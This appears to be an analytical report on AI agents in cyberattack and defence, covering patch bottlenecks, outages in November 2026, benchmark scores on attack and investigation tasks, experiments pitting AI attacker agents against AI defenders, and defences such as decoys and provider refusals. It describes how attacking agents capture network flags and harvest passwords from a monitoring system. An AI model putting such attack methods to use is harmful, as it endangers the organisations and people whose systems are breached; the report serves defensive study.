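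Later models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, find far more flaws. AI bug reports have also improved. In an IAPS report, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that in 2025, AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws flooded programmes that pay for bug reports. By April 2026, they write, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than it did before people used AI to write reports.

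### Testing and installing patches

A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and Lohn points out that installing patches has usually taken much longer than writing them. Installation is slow because it can mean restarting systems that people depend on, and because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many industries.

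Amdahl's law also applies here. Suppose a company takes ten days to find a flaw, five to write a patch, and 30 to test and install it. If agents cut the first two stages to one day combined, the total falls from 45 days to 31. Adding more bug-finding agents cannot bring the total below 30 days. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by speeding up patch testing than by speeding up patch writing.

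Some problems remain even if testing becomes fast. A hardware flaw may have no fix, or only one that slows the machine down. Small software projects may have nobody to fix flaws. When Carlini and colleagues contacted browser extension developers, only one responded. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect software companies to patch different technologies at different speeds, which could mean "a few years of constant hacks" (article summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

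Finding flaws faster can also leave a company further behind on patching. A staff that can install 100 patches a month keeps up when 90 arrive, but if the number triples to 270, the backlog grows by 170 a month and passes 2,000 within a year. Agents can pick out the most urgent patches, but attackers can then look for systems that still lack the others.

### The outages of November 2026

The staff can also work faster and test less. This may have contributed to a series of outages in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026. Parekh (2026) lists seven in *AI*. They affected Microsoft's email, the software company Workday, Chase bank, United Airlines, Apple's online services, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights nationwide. All seven organisations said the cause was not a hack. Secretary of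 State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*).

The evidence that AI contributed indirectly to the outages is uneven. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) both repeat a Washington Sun report. That report cited three anonymous sources, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI models had found. The evidence is stronger for the NSA's outage. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed it to such patching. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

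Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for The New York Times, wrote that people were finding flaws at three times the previous year's pace. She also wrote that attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before it became known. She thinks this pressure leads organisations to install updates too quickly. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

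Skipping tests can still be a sensible choice. Suppose another week of testing would cut the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a break-in. Testing is worthwhile only if an outage would cost at least two-thirds as much as a break-in. If attackers run more agents and the added chance of a break-in rises to 3 points, an outage would have to cost at least twice as much as a break-in. Attack agents can therefore cause outages even at companies they never break into, because those companies have good reason to install patches without testing them fully.

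### How far more compute helps an investigation

Extra compute may help an attacker more than it helps somebody investigating an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested many models on both kinds of work in July 2026. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges. For defence, the agents searched a fictional company's security records to answer 31 questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The researchers limited spending to $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80.

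| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

On the investigations, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. Opus 4.8 scored highest with only 603 calls in the whole test. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 calls and scored 21 percentage points lower. Doubling its budget to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point.

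Kassianik and colleagues explain this by how the two kinds of agent use the extra money. An attacking agent gets more attempts and more chances to recover from a false start. An investigating agent that has already overlooked the crucial record often just makes more unhelpful searches.

The contrast between attack and defence is not clear. GPT-5.5 gained more from the larger budget on defence than on attack. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91 percent of the defence points for $0.80, so it had little left to gain. Most models also stopped improving on the attack tasks after around 50 tool calls. The investigation questions come from an old public dataset, and some models had apparently memorised the answers. GPT-5.5 earned 55 percent of the points without any records to search.

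If the result holds for real incidents, defenders should use extra compute to investigate more alarms rather than spend longer on each one. The extra investigations would be cheap. DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 36 tool calls per question, which would take 22 minutes at the pace of vLLM's coding sessions. A rented server with eight B300 GPUs running 300 copies of the model could therefore complete about 800 such investigations an hour for $34.

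### False alarms and staff approval

Suppose a company's security software raises 10,000 alarms a day and five of them are real. Its agents recognise 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the others. They will pass on about 105 alarms a day, of which only one in 22 is real. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each, checking them all will take 35 hours of work a day. More copies of the same agent would not shorten the list, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

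The company could let its agents act without waiting for a person, but they would disconnect about 100 machines a day by mistake. Lohn notes that many organisations require approval before anybody stops a program or wipes a computer, and that attackers face fewer such rules. Approval takes time, but it limits the damage when an agent is wrong or an attacker has deceived it.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

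*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes one of the few experiments in which AI agents defended a network while another agent attacked it. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. On a network of six machines, the researchers compared three ways of placing defenders that used the same model.

| Defenders | Flags the attacker took in an hour | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – |
| One agent, protecting one web server | 4 of 6 | $10.39 |
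| Six agents, one on each machine | 0 of 6 | About $11 |
| One agent, managing all six machines | 0 of 6 | $2.81 |

Protecting one server did not stop the attacker because a second server had the same flaw. On a network of 30 machines, one agent protecting one machine made almost no difference. The attacker took 18 to 21 flags, compared with 20 without a defender. The study's headline claim that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent leaves out these results. The attack failed only when defenders made all 30 machines unreachable.

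The researchers also used two more realistic networks, giving the defender a 30-minute head start. On the company network, the defender delayed Opus 4.6's success from about four hours to 12 and reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to six. The defender had changed the passwords of all the company's user accounts but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the new passwords, and the attacker found them there.

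The other network represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, shut it out 16 minutes later and lost no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had taken over the whole network in about 48 hours over several sessions. In undefended sessions of 4 to 12 hours, it had captured three to eight machines, so the defender probably saved a few machines rather than all of them.

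Running many agents can do little to improve a defense. On the company network, a smaller model, alias2-mini, ran 66 agents in parallel and detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results are only a rough guide, because the researchers ran most arrangements only once. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the experiment probably makes detection look easier than it is. Some researchers work for the companies that sell alias2-mini and the two realistic networks.

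### Lohn's calculation for very many attackers

In a second paper, Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many defences an organisation needs as the number of attackers grows. Suppose an attack has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Each extra defence multiplies an attack's chance of success by p, the chance that the defence fails, so the number of attacks an organisation can withstand grows exponentially with the number of defences. In the table, the defences are weak, each failing 43 percent of the time, and the total risk is held at about 0.1 percent.

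| Attacks | Defences needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 18 |
| 5 million | 26 |

A thousandfold increase in attacks therefore requires only about eight more defences. Lohn acknowledges that eight is still a lot for a real company, since each defence costs money and may slow staff down.

Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so once an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. Attackers then have to finish before anybody detects them. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through is under 5 percent. If the organisation doubles the number of defences, their difficulty or the chance of detection, the risk falls to around one in 100 million.

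Under the same formula, such a defence fails if the chance of detection falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, because about 70 of the 100,000 attackers then get through. An organisation that overestimates its ability to detect intruders could therefore believe it was almost perfectly safe when a break-in was certain.

Both formulas assume that the defences fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that a single fault, such as a factory password on the monitoring system, lets an attacker past all of them, the risk cannot fall below 1 percent. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but OpenAI's agents did share what they learned in July. Other simplifications make the defenders' position look worse than it is. Copies of one agent are not fully independent attackers, and a repair that the defenders make after catching one can also stop the rest.

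### The warning that attackers may gain

Adkins, Evron and Schneier are more worried. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), they argue that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI threatens "to tip the scales completely". They also argue that organisations are losing the time they have relied on to install a patch after a flaw becomes known. Schneier adds in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI is greatly increasing the number of people who can attack without much skill, which would raise N in Lohn's formula.

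Adkins and her co-authors also describe how defenders might catch up, though they call all of this speculation. AI would first help researchers find more flaws, and companies would then make such searches routine. Developers could repair flaws before releasing their software. Eventually an organisation's own agents might patch the programs it runs without waiting for the developers, although it is unclear who would be responsible if a patch broke something.

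One disagreement is about how much speed matters. Lohn expects it to matter less than many people think, because much of an attack is already automatic and defenders can deliberately slow some steps. If both sides become ten times faster, attackers can make ten times as many attempts, but each is as likely to succeed as before, and a few more defences would make up for the extra attempts. Adkins and her co-authors emphasise patching, where the two sides do not speed up equally. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an agent has worked out how, while the defender still has to test and install the patch.

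The two analyses also concern different kinds of victim. Lohn's calculation describes an organisation with many working defences, but a website's only defence may be up-to-date software. If that defence fails 1 percent of the time, at least one of a thousand independent attacks is almost certain to succeed. Both analyses can therefore be right. A bank with many layers of protection may hold out against very large numbers of agents, while small websites, like many of the Cairn campaign's targets, do not.

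Events in 2026 have so far given more support to the warning about time. Google counted twice as many exploited zero-days in August as in an average month earlier in the year, and the November outages suggest that some organisations are already struggling to patch quickly. But Lohn had also identified installing patches as the main bottleneck, and there are no comparable figures for well-defended organisations.

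### Defences that work against many copies at once

Every copy an attacker adds gives defenders another chance to notice the operation, and some defences take advantage of this.

**Recognising shared behaviour.** If copies of one agent behave alike, a defender who identifies one can help others block the rest. Suppose each of 1,000 targets has a 1 percent chance of recognising an attack and warning the others. The first warning would come after 100 attacks on average, leaving about 900 targets that could prepare. Mittelsteadt and colleagues doubt that such warnings will work as well against agents as against worms, because agents can change their methods from one target to the next. Researchers have found distinctive traces in some criminal campaigns, but no controlled test has measured how long a description of an agent's behaviour remains useful.

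When defenders make each attempt harder, even a small extra cost per attempt adds up for an attacker who makes thousands. In the Cairn campaign, another $4 per attempt would have roughly doubled the cost per success, from $50 to about $100. Even then, the cost alone would probably be too low to deter anybody.

Delays may work better. Lohn's examples include locking an account after several wrong passwords and requiring a person to approve large file transfers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides a partial test. On the healthcare and government network, alias2-mini never detected the attacker, but strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out for more than four and a half hours. The same kind of protection had not kept the attacker out for 48 hours. These ordinary defences therefore gain time, which helps only if somebody uses it to find the attacker. They also inconvenience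 legitimate users.

**Decoys.** A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that exists only to attract intruders. If 5 percent of the machines on a network are decoys, an intruder that chooses 20 machines at random has a 64 percent chance of touching at least one. Because staff have no reason to use a decoy, an alarm from one is much less likely to be false than other alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building decoys specifically for AI agents, which would also let researchers observe how the agents behave, but they give no test results. Defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* could set up decoys, but the study did not measure their effect.

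**Action by providers.** A model or computing provider can stop every copy that depends on one account. Providers can also have their models refuse to help. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack tasks, while refusals affected five of its 93 defensive investigations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the attack attempts. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87 percent of the attack tasks. Verification may let a provider block unverified users without blocking legitimate testers, although other conditions may also have changed between the two runs.

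Refusals don't stop attackers who switch to a different model. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none of the attack tasks and solved 86 percent of them. When an attacker spreads the work over several models and companies, no single provider sees the whole operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want providers to share alerts in a common format through an international exchange, which does not yet exist. The Cairn campaign appears to have used both Claude Code and DeepSeek, so its DeepSeek agents could have continued even if Anthropic had closed the attackers' accounts.
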